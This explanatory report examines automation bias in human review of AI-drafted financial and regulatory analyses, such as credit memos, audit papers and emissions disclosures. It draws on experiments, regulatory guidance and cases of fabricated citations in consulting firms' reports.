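# Automation bias in human review of AI-drafted financial and regulatory analyses

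## AI drafts, human review and automation bias

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, where pilots use autopilots and warning systems. It is now a practical problem in offices, because banks, audit firms, companies and public bodies let AI systems write analyses and rely on a person to catch the mistakes. Below, "AI draft" means all or part of an analysis that an AI system has written and a person checks before use. The "reviewer" is the person who checks the draft and can correct, reject or approve it.

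The drafts discussed here are credit memos (a bank's case for or against a loan), audit papers, investment research, companies' greenhouse gas disclosures, compliance filings, and regulatory impact analyses, in which a public body estimates the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. A mistake in any of them can reach people who never saw the sources, and some published reports have cited works that do not exist.

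Crew resource management (CRM) trains airline crews to communicate, share workload and speak up so that they can catch their own errors. Airlines combine it with a fixed role, the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight path, the systems and the other pilot while that pilot flies. How much of this could help someone reviewing a long document alone depends on what that person can see, so the next step is to follow one document from start to finish.

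### From source documents to a loan

A credit memo presents the underwriters' assessment of a borrower to the committee that approves the loan. *Credit Memo Automation* (2025), a blog post by S&P Global, which sells such software, describes the memo as a natural candidate for AI because it has strict guidelines, an established structure and a large stock of source material. Suppose a food wholesaler asks its bank for a €4 million loan.

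An analyst who builds the memo by hand first collects data from accounting platforms, market data subscriptions and internal files. Smart Capital Center's *From origination to closing*, another vendor's page, says the drafting takes half a day to a full day for commercial property loans. An AI tool collects the sources itself. A client's team in a case study by S&P Global (2026) counted this as an advantage, because the tool draws on the full range of sources every time, whereas an analyst chooses where to look according to the time available. That is a fair point, but the analyst who gathered the wholesaler's accounts had also read some of them, while the reviewer of an AI draft sees a list of files at best and knows their contents only if she opens them.

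The software then extracts figures, computes ratios and writes the text. The reviewer now sees finished prose and, in products like S&P Global's, links from its statements to the source data. These links make it quick to check statements in the draft but don't help the reviewer notice omissions. For example, if a note to the wholesaler's accounts shows that one supermarket chain buys 45% of its goods and the draft never mentions this, the draft will have no link to that fact.

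The reviewer has the draft, the links and the sources, but how much of them she looks at depends on how much time she has. According to *Why Relationship Reviews Take Two Days*, by the vendor nCino, a banker who uses the company's AI agent "opens a finished draft ready to check", and customers complete a relationship review (the periodic reassessment of an existing borrower) in 60 to 70% less time. That figure does not measure how many errors the bankers found before and after the change.

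At sign-off, the credit committee sees the memo and the reviewer's name. It cannot tell from these whether she recomputed the wholesaler's interest cover from the accounts or only read the number and found it plausible.

The bank then uses the memo to set the interest rate and the covenants, which are conditions that the borrower must keep, such as a minimum ratio of earnings to interest. The figures are also reused more than they used to be, since nCino's agent re-tests covenants against the terms on file and S&P Global's tool refreshes a whole memo with a click. A wrong term on file would reappear in every new version, after the reviewer has moved on to other files. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026), accounting advisers say that banks use AI mainly for legwork, such as updating collateral values and matching terms across loan documents, while people still decide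 how much to set aside for loans that may go bad. Those people are working from inputs that AI has prepared.

Auditors already use generative AI to summarise contracts, write memos and extract information for their workpapers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit*. Companies are also drafting portions of their financial reports with generative tools, according to remarks by members of the US audit regulator's board, reported by the law firm King & Spalding. An auditor may therefore use an AI draft to check a text that was itself first drafted by AI.

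### Terms for what goes wrong

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms that automation bias usually takes. One is the commission error, in which a person follows a wrong machine output although other available information contradicts it. Suppose a wholesaler earned €1.8 million before interest and paid €0.6 million in interest, so its earnings cover the interest three times. The AI draft puts the interest at €0.45 million and the cover at four times. The reviewer makes a commission error if she approves the draft even though the accounts are open on her other screen.

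In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. The supermarket chain is the example: the draft lists four risks, the reviewer considers those four, and dependence on a single customer never comes up. Two things have failed here and they need separate names. The gap in the draft is missing content, meaning a fact, risk or rule that the draft should contain and does not. The omission error is the reviewer's. (Audit guidance sometimes uses "omission" for the gap in the draft, which invites confusion.)

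Kahn and colleagues also describe a case from office work that involved no AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system's users accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, preferring the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that is usually right. It occurs mostly when other tasks compete for attention. For example, a reviewer who has checked thirty drafts without finding an error, and has five more memos due by the end of the quarter, might stop opening the source links. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency and automation bias in novices and experts, and treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

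People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by discounting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer makes the memo worse if she replaces the tool's sales forecast with her own guess because she remembers one bad miss, even though the tool's forecasts have beaten hers for two years.

The catch rate and the number of false flags measure how well a review works. The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds. If the wholesaler's memo contains five wrong figures and she finds three, it is 60%. A false flag is a correct item that the reviewer marks as wrong, such as a lease liability that she takes for a mistake because it differs from last year's. In ordinary work the catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how many errors the draft contained. One way to measure it is to place known errors, called seeded errors, in a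 draft, check which ones the reviewer finds, and remove them all before the draft is used.

A check is independent if the person making it has not first seen the answer being checked or the first checker's verdict. If the reviewer had written down the wholesaler's main risks before opening the draft, she might have listed the supermarket chain.

### How many errors remain

A simple formula connects the quality of the draft with the quality of the review:

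errors left = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 5% of the 100 figures in a memo are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. On average, she finds 3.5 of the 5 errors and misses 1.5. If the bank then buys a better model that gets only 1% of the figures wrong, and the reviewer grows less watchful and catches only 40% of the errors, an average of 0.6 errors remain.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors in draft | Errors left |
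| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 70% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 25% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 40% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 1 | 1.0 |

So weaker review doesn't necessarily make the document worse. With the 1% model, the memo would contain fewer errors than the old one even if the reviewer caught nothing. With a model that errs on 2% of figures, it would be no worse than the old one as long as she caught at least 25% of the errors. But the chance that any given error survives review has doubled from 30% to 60%, which matters a great deal if that error is the one that makes the loan fail. The formula gives every error the same weight.

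It also leaves out several things that can reverse the result, including the volume of reviews. A 60% cut in the time per review, the lower end of nCino's range, lets a banker complete 2.5 times as many. If the bank spent all of the saved time on more reviews, 2.5 memos with 0.6 errors each would put 1.5 errors into circulation, as many as the single memo did before.

A reviewer can also introduce errors by "correcting" figures that were right. Suppose she does this to 2% of the correct figures. In the old memo, she would add 1.9 errors (2% of 95) and remove 3.5, so her review would still help. In the new memo, she would add about 2 errors and remove 0.4, so the bank would do better to leave the draft alone. The 2% is made up, but in general, as drafts improve, there are fewer errors to find and more correct figures to spoil.

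The formula also does not easily account for missing content, because the 100 items are the figures on the page. A reviewer could check every figure and still leave out the supermarket chain.

### Who must review, and who answers for the result

Audit has the most explicit rules. Under *AS 1201*, the supervision standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the engagement partner is responsible for the audit and for supervising the team. The partner and anyone assisting with supervision must review the team's work to evaluate whether it was done and documented, whether it met its objectives and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner must also personally review the documentation of significant judgements and findings. Delegating part of this work does not reduce the partner's responsibility.

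The standard was written for human staff. It ties the extent of supervision partly to the "knowledge, skill, and ability" of each team member, and how this applies to software is unclear. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* notes that no formal safe harbor exists, so firms assume that the older standards permit AI if they validate it properly. The usual advice, which the Journal of Accountancy repeats, is to review AI output much as one reviews staff work.

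British auditors have more specific guidance. In March 2026, their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes as the first from any audit regulator. The FRC expects a competent reviewer to evaluate whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and fit for its purpose, and to be aware of automation bias. It suggests that the reviewer may form an independent view, for instance by identifying the risks of misstatement herself and comparing them with the tool's list.

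The FRC also accepts the trade-off in the formula. If a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, a firm may review its output less extensively. But in the FRC's worked example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the hypothetical firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes, because it doubts that current models are consistent enough. The accountancy body ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* states that "the human auditor is always accountable".

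Rules about who is accountable do not specify where in the workflow the checking should happen. Britton (2026) argues in *AI in audit* that most firms have not worked out where they need human judgement, how the software should prompt for it, or who is accountable when it doesn't happen. She cites a survey of 1,005 audit and accounting professionals in which two-thirds of firms had AI in their strategy or in pilots and 7% called themselves extremely prepared.

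Guidance for American banks changed twice in 2026. In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined two other agencies in replacing their guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell does not interpret this as an exemption, since banks' general duties of risk management and governance still apply. In November the OCC issued its *Super Intelligence* (2026) bulletin on banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence (SI)". The accompanying framework for examiners, OCC (2026), covers credit decisions among other uses and has a section on human-in-the-loop controls, under which a person directs, authorises or reviews what a system does.

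Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, think retaining overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop.

Unlike any of these, the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias in law. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of this explicit mention. Awareness may not be enough, since *Complacency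 and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The provider is also the one required to make awareness possible, while the bank decides how many memos a reviewer must finish in a day.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and most of the documents considered here fall outside that class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Act's list of high-risk stand-alone uses as exhaustive. The list includes evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a system that scores mortgage applicants is high-risk. But a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets and financial statements is not, even where the owner personally backs the company's loan. The wholesaler's memo is therefore not high-risk, and neither are tools that only value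 collateral or only monitor a bank's exposures after it has lent. The list also omits audit papers, investment research, emissions disclosures, regulatory impact analyses and compliance filings as such.

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class, but a provider may claim an exemption if the tool does narrow procedural or preparatory work and does not profile people. This could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of the year.

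An amendment to the Act has postponed these duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring of individuals, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until 2 December 2027, a bank that lets AI assess mortgage applicants has no obligation under Article 14. Under the draft's interpretation, a bank that uses AI only for memos on companies will have no such obligation even after that date.

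## Which errors AI drafts contain and which ones reviewers catch

A reviewer can find some errors in ten seconds and others only by spending an afternoon checking the accounts. The formula for the errors left after review does not account for this difference. The table sorts errors that could appear in the food wholesaler's memo by what the reviewer has to do to find them, roughly from easiest to hardest.

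| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistyped figure | Interest of €0.6 million appears as €0.9 million | Comparing the figure with the source |
| Right figure, wrong place | Last year's interest stands in for this year's | Reading the row and column headings in the source |
| Fabricated or misused source | The memo cites a market study that does not exist, or one about another country | Searching for the study and reading it |
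| Misapplied rule | The loan agreement's definition of debt excludes leases, but the draft includes them | Knowing the definition |
| Faulty inference | Sales rose 8% and the draft infers growing demand, but prices also rose 8% | Thinking of other explanations and testing them |
| Missing content | The draft never mentions the supermarket chain | Searching the sources without the draft as a guide |

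Links from a draft to its sources work well for catching mistyped figures. They are less useful when the draft copies a figure correctly but applies it to the wrong thing, because the number is in the source. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, gives an example in its investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations*. PwC Middle East reported that China had 13 million public charging points, citing the International Energy Agency. The agency's figure for 2024 was 3.58 million. In its data, 13 million is the number of electric cars sold in China, so a quick search for the number would have seemed to confirm the claim.

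When the tool misapplies a rule, the source links can even mislead the reviewer. If the tool wrongly counts leases as debt, every figure in the debt ratio still links to the right cell in the accounts. The reviewer can check every link, find no mistake and approve a wrong ratio.

A faulty inference can also consist largely of true parts. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a case study in a KPMG report that described Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, as using AI agents for real-time analytics. The closest source was a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit funding a Swedish start-up that develops an AI platform for managing energy. Both companies and the investment are real, but the investment does not show that Verbund uses the start-up's product.

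### Missing content

An AI tool might write memos on two wholesalers, one that sells 45% of its goods to a single supermarket chain and one that sells to 300 small shops, and mention customers in neither. However carefully a reviewer reads the memos, they cannot tell from the text which one leaves out a serious risk, because the difference is in the accounts.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes a similar argument about legal drafts. A lawyer can check an invented citation or a misquoted source against the record. But if a draft leaves out a controlling precedent, nothing in the draft shows the omission, and according to Williams the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. Williams concludes that "review of the output cannot discharge the duty, even in principle".

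An experienced lender expects a memo to discuss customers and may notice when one doesn't. She still has to open the accounts to learn whether the omission matters, but she knows where to look. Her experience helps much less with risks specific to one borrower. For example, a note to the accounts might mention that the lease on a wholesaler's only warehouse ends next spring. To find that, someone has to read the notes, which is a large part of the work the tool was supposed to save.

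### How often the errors occur

To use the formula, a bank needs the error rate of its own tool on its own memos. Models change so fast that a rate measured on 2024 or 2025 models would be misleading for a bank that uses a current one, and probably too high. Rates don't transfer well between tasks either. Williams argues that a lawyer needs evidence about a particular tool on a particular task, and criticises existing studies of legal tools for measuring how often a tool fails but not how serious the failures are or how likely a person is to notice them. A bank also needs all three measurements.

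A bank can estimate how often its AI tool gets figures wrong by independently checking a sample of them. The sample has to be large. If the tool gets 1% of figures wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The bank would need to check about 300 figures without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. These calculations assume that errors are independent, but one misread column heading can make a dozen figures wrong.

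### An experiment with emissions tables

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured catch rates separately for several types of error. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for short paid tasks, and asked them to check figures from companies' greenhouse gas disclosures.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along its value chain. The bottom of every screen listed the rules for a valid figure, such as that it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

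Despite the wording, the researchers wrote the figures by hand, without AI, to control the errors. They modelled these errors on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier study of such tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise, even though the rules were on the screen.

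Automation bias alone is unlikely to explain the 31%, because on another table, for BlackBerry, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure that they believed came from an AI. Too much trust would have led them to accept it. To recognize that the figure was correct, participants had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions either from the average emissions of the local grid or from their own electricity contracts. Many participants probably did not understand these two items. Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment does not measure how much the suggestions contributed.

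Because reviewers catch some types of error more often than others, a reviewer's catch rate can fall as drafts improve, even if she is just as careful. Suppose a draft contains ten errors: four wrong digits, four figures from the wrong cell and two misapplied rules. At the rates above, she catches seven of them on average, or 70%. If a newer model makes only one digit error and one wrong-cell error but still misapplies two rules, she catches 2.2 of the four on average, or 55%. The reviewed document has 1.8 errors left instead of 3, but her manager might conclude from the lower catch rate that she has become complacent. The example assumes that newer models reduce the simple errors first, which seems likely but may not hold for every tool.

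### Corrections, bonuses, early errors and attitudes

Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The others only had to click. Participants who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, but their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. In a regression controlling for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and attitudes to AI, the requirement had no effect on accuracy.

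People can miss more errors without becoming less accurate if they also raise fewer false flags, meaning that they reject fewer correct figures. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones. Suppose, using numbers made up to fit the averages, that the requirement lowers the catch rate from 68% to 64% and the false-flag rate from 36% to 26%. The average participant then catches 0.16 fewer errors but raises 0.3 fewer false flags, so accuracy rises from 66% to 68%. If the false-flag rate fell by only 5 percentage points, the two effects would roughly cancel out, as they do in the regression.

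Beck and colleagues think that participants avoided the extra work, which would reduce both correct and false flags. The requirement may also have helped some people, since looking for the correct figure in the table may have shown them that the given figure was already right. Reviewing software can create the same imbalance if approving takes one click but rejecting requires replacement text. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group rejects.

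Half of the participants also learned, just before they started, that the most accurate tenth would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of everyone's £1.95. This made no meaningful difference. The bonus was worth about seven pence to an average participant, so we can't infer much from the result about a reviewer whose promotion depends on her work. Beck and colleagues point out that participants may also have been doing their best already. The ten tables took about nine minutes, which was too little time for even a motivated participant to learn the rules for Scope 2 emissions.

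In the last variation, the figures supplied with the first three tables were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Participants did not become less careful on the next seven tables after seeing correct figures, or more suspicious after seeing wrong ones. The version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) also reports no meaningful effect of early errors or the bonus. However, three tables are a short history, and the result may not hold for a reviewer who has already approved thirty clean memos.

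Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants caught more errors and raised more false alarms, but were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more enthusiastic half of those who had. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, and telling a reviewer to be sceptical might not have the same effect.

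Sceptics also had an advantage that they would lose in most offices, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have reached 57% accuracy, not far below the participants' average. Compare an imaginary sceptic, who catches 75% of errors and rejects 30% of correct figures, with an enthusiast, who catches 65% and rejects 20%:

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
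| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with 4 of 7 figures wrong | 73% | 71% |
| Accuracy with 5 of 100 figures wrong | 70% | 79% |
| Errors missed among the 5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| False flags among the 95 correct figures | 28.5 | 19 |

The sceptical reviewer is more accurate than the other reviewer in the experiment but less accurate on a realistic memo, and misses fewer errors in both. The better choice for a bank depends on the cost of resolving a false flag and the potential cost of a missed error. Both reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiment, because people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare.

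Other features of the experiment also limit how far its results apply to a bank or an audit firm. The participants were not professionals, and someone who prepares emissions reports for a living should do much better than 31% on the reporting rules. But participants always had the source table in front of them, whereas someone reviewing a memo has to decide to open the accounts. The experiment also did not test whether participants notice missing content, because every question concerned a figure on the screen.

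Participants spent about the same time on a table whether its figures were wrong (54 seconds on average) or correct (55 seconds), so a manager could not have found the errors by checking where people slowed down. In the regression, participants who took longer overall caught more errors but also flagged more correct figures as wrong.

### Errors that passed review at consulting firms

Since 2025, outsiders have found false citations and unsupported claims in reports by several large consulting and accounting firms. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two such reports that governments had paid for. In Australia, a researcher noticed that a 237-page Deloitte report on the welfare system cited nonexistent papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte had to refund part of its fee of about $290,000,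 and it disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a generative AI system.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report on health care staffing. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report drew on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with studies they had not worked on. Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support "a small number of research citations".

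In both countries, Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. The statements Paoli quotes do not explain how the false citations got through Deloitte's review. Removing a nonexistent paper should weaken an analysis that relied on it, and if the analysis never relied on it, the citation misled readers about where the conclusion came from.

KPMG withdrew its report on agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) in June 2026, eight months after publishing it. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's descriptions of their AI use were wrong. GPTZero judged five of the report's 45 citations to be accurate. It found altered titles or invented details in 28 and considered the other 12 too vague to assess.

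GPTZero also checked whether the 33 sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. By its count, 12 did, 7 did in part and 14 did not. The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether the source supported the claim. Two of the five accurate citations, including the one for UBS, did not support their claims, while six of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinated led to sources that did. A reviewer who checked only that each source existed as cited would have passed the UBS claim and questioned several supported ones.

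KPMG already expected its staff to follow guidelines that should have prevented this. The guidelines include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", according to a KPMG statement reproduced in Going Concern's *KPMG redefines excellence in the age of AI*. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG double-checked the citations or claims. If that is right, there was no review, so the case is not evidence of automation bias in a reviewer.

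A similar case at PwC became public in July 2026. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* verified errors that GPTZero had found in four PwC Middle East reports. One report claimed that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse. None of the cited sources supported the claim, and GPTZero found little public evidence that the framework existed outside the report.

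In another of the reports, the web address in a footnote still contained a tag from ChatGPT, which a reviewer could have spotted without opening any of the sources.

GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in a 2025 paper on agriculture by Accenture's African arm and IE University, according to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). Accenture denies that AI caused its errors. The 31 in the headline includes 16 citations from two papers by Accenture researchers that were not official company publications. The cited studies may not all be invented, because GPTZero's definition also covers real publications with a wrong title, author or date.

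Accenture told the *Financial Times* that a review it conducted after the errors came to light had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but it declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. One of the disputed claims was that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. According to GPTZero, the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. A reviewer who opened the study could have caught this mistake whether a person or a machine had made it.

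### Why the known failures are mostly citations

Outsiders can check a citation with a search engine. GPTZero found the KPMG and PwC reports through an automated search for false citations, so those are the errors we would expect it to find. Some people could check claims from their own knowledge. UBS knows how it uses AI, and Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher named in the Canadian report, knew that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

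Hardly anyone outside the bank can check the wholesaler's memo, because neither the memo nor the financial model behind it is public. The memo might assume 6% annual sales growth when the wholesaler's contracts support only 2%. If the wholesaler defaults three years later, the bank may well blame the economy.

News reports can give a badly distorted picture of which errors reviewers miss. If reviewers let through 100 false citations and 100 wrong assumptions, and outsiders discover 20% of the citations but only 1% of the assumptions, newspapers will report on 20 false citations and one wrong assumption. A firm that relies on these reports might buy a citation checker without improving its review of assumptions.

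The published cases can't provide a catch rate either, because they include only errors that got past any checks the firms made, and outsiders don't know how many others the reviewers caught. They also don't show how common such failures are, since that would require knowing how many reports GPTZero searched without finding anything. Most of these reports promoted the firms' expertise, and a firm might review such material less carefully than an audit paper or a loan.

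None of these cases was about missing content. To discover that Deloitte or KPMG had left out an important fact, an outsider would have had to research the subject independently, and would have needed a reason to do so.

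## Why a reviewer accepts a wrong machine answer

The wholesaler's interest is €0.45 million in the draft memo and €0.6 million in the accounts. A reviewer who approves the wrong figure may never have opened the accounts. She may have opened them but skimmed the page without taking in the number. Or she may have read €0.6 million and decided that the lower figure was justified, perhaps assuming that the tool had deducted interest the wholesaler earned on its deposits.

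A reviewer may approve a wrong number because they didn't open the accounts, or because they read the right number there and trusted the tool more. The approved memo looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. Software that displays the accounts next to the draft would help the first reviewer but do little for the second.

### A flight task with an imperfect aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka first checked whether people would miss the same events without a machine to rely on. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They spent most of their attention on keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. The flights contained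 100 such events.

In Skitka's study, half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and displayed what to do. It announced 94 of the 100 events and gave correct instructions for 88 of those 94. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that their other instruments were always accurate. They could check the aid against those instruments on the same screen.

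| Average per student | With aid | Without aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed almost none of the six unannounced events, so the events were easy to notice. Students with the aid missed 41% of them. Because both groups faced the same events, general inattention can't explain these omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors by following about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six.

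The students did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time. A reviewer who sincerely describes her AI tool as unreliable may therefore still rely on it. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). However, they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

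The aided students still did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12, for a net gain of 5. At these rates, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about one event in five. That estimate weights all events equally and assumes that people would rely just as much on a worse aid. The aid also did not free up attention for the rest of the work, as students who had it were no better at following the target and found the task just as difficult.

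### Contradictory evidence in plain view

A student who followed a wrong instruction may have either ignored the gauges or read them and believed the aid instead. To tell these explanations apart, Skitka wrote scenarios in which nobody could overlook the contradictory evidence.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student first had to state correctly what the computer and the gauges recommended, and then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The computer and the gauges were each described as 50%, 80% or 90% reliable, and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

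Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Since the two were equally reliable across all the choices, students with no preference would average zero. The actual average was 0.01. It was −0.01 among 69 students who imagined driving a car that might be overheating, and 0.04 among 61 who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. In the aircraft scenario, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

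People who notice contradictory evidence do not generally give it less weight than the computer's answer. In the flight task, the students knew that the gauges were always right, so they would presumably have followed the gauges if they had read them. Skitka concludes that they failed to check, which she calls "short-circuited analysis".

The scenarios cannot rule out that students in the flight task looked at a gauge without taking it in, because comprehension questions made sure that everyone in the scenarios had taken it in. The averages also hide a split among students in the aircraft scenario, where one group leaned towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

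A bank's reviewer also has a harder judgement to make, because nobody tells her that the tool is right 80% of the time and that her own reading of the accounts is right 90% of the time. When she sees €0.6 million, she might reasonably wonder whether she has missed an adjustment. Giving too little weight to contradictory evidence could therefore be a bigger problem in a bank than it was in the scenarios.

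Skitka also found a preference for action. In the car and reactor scenarios, one source, either the computer or the gauges, indicated a problem that called for stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, while the other indicated that all was well. Students tended to follow the source that indicated a problem. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated the problem and −0.38 when the gauges did, with positive values favouring the computer. In the car scenario, the preference disappeared when stopping meant getting stuck in a dangerous neighbourhood.

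Some of the 3.92 commission errors may reflect this preference, because the aid's wrong instructions always called for pressing a button. The preference probably matters less in document review, where approving the draft is the option that requires no further work.

### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, uses a model of attention to explain why people may accept a machine's wrong answer without looking for other evidence. In this model, how closely someone checks a machine depends on the machine (especially how reliable and consistent it has been), the person (for example, their general attitude to automation) and the situation (especially how much other work they have). When these factors combine unfavourably, the person pays less attention to information that would expose an error.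 They consult fewer sources, or look at them without properly processing what they show, and this has no visible effect until the machine is wrong.

The model thus allows for a case that Skitka's scenarios could not test, in which a reviewer scrolls through the wholesaler's accounts while thinking about her next memo. If the bank's software records which files she opened, it will log this as a check.

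Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how the problem can grow. When people skip a check and the machine is right, nothing bad happens, so they become more inclined to skip the next one. Noticing a failure makes them less inclined to skip checks. If 1% of the figures in a bank's memos are wrong, a reviewer who leaves one figure unchecked in every memo will let an error through about once in 100 memos, and she will learn nothing from it unless someone discovers the error.

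The review links complacency to competing tasks that are manual, like the joystick in the flight task. A queue of unfinished memos also competes for a reviewer's attention, but less directly, because she can put the other memos aside for an hour, while the joystick needed a hand on it all the time. How far the finding applies to her therefore depends partly on whether her employer lets her set the other memos aside.

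Experts are prone to complacency too, and the review concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Based on the model, this may be because people who practise with a reliable machine also get used to skipping checks without consequences. Expertise should still help a reviewer recognise an error in front of her, such as a debt ratio that wrongly includes leases, but it won't necessarily make her check the loan agreement.

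### Why people miss rare errors

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, even without a machine to advise them. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and report whether it is there. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that participants missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to this effect too.

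Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell targets from other things (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before they report a target (the criterion). Both follow from the hit rate H, which is the share of targets that people report, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of target-free images in which they report one:

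sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher criterion means people are more reluctant to report a target.

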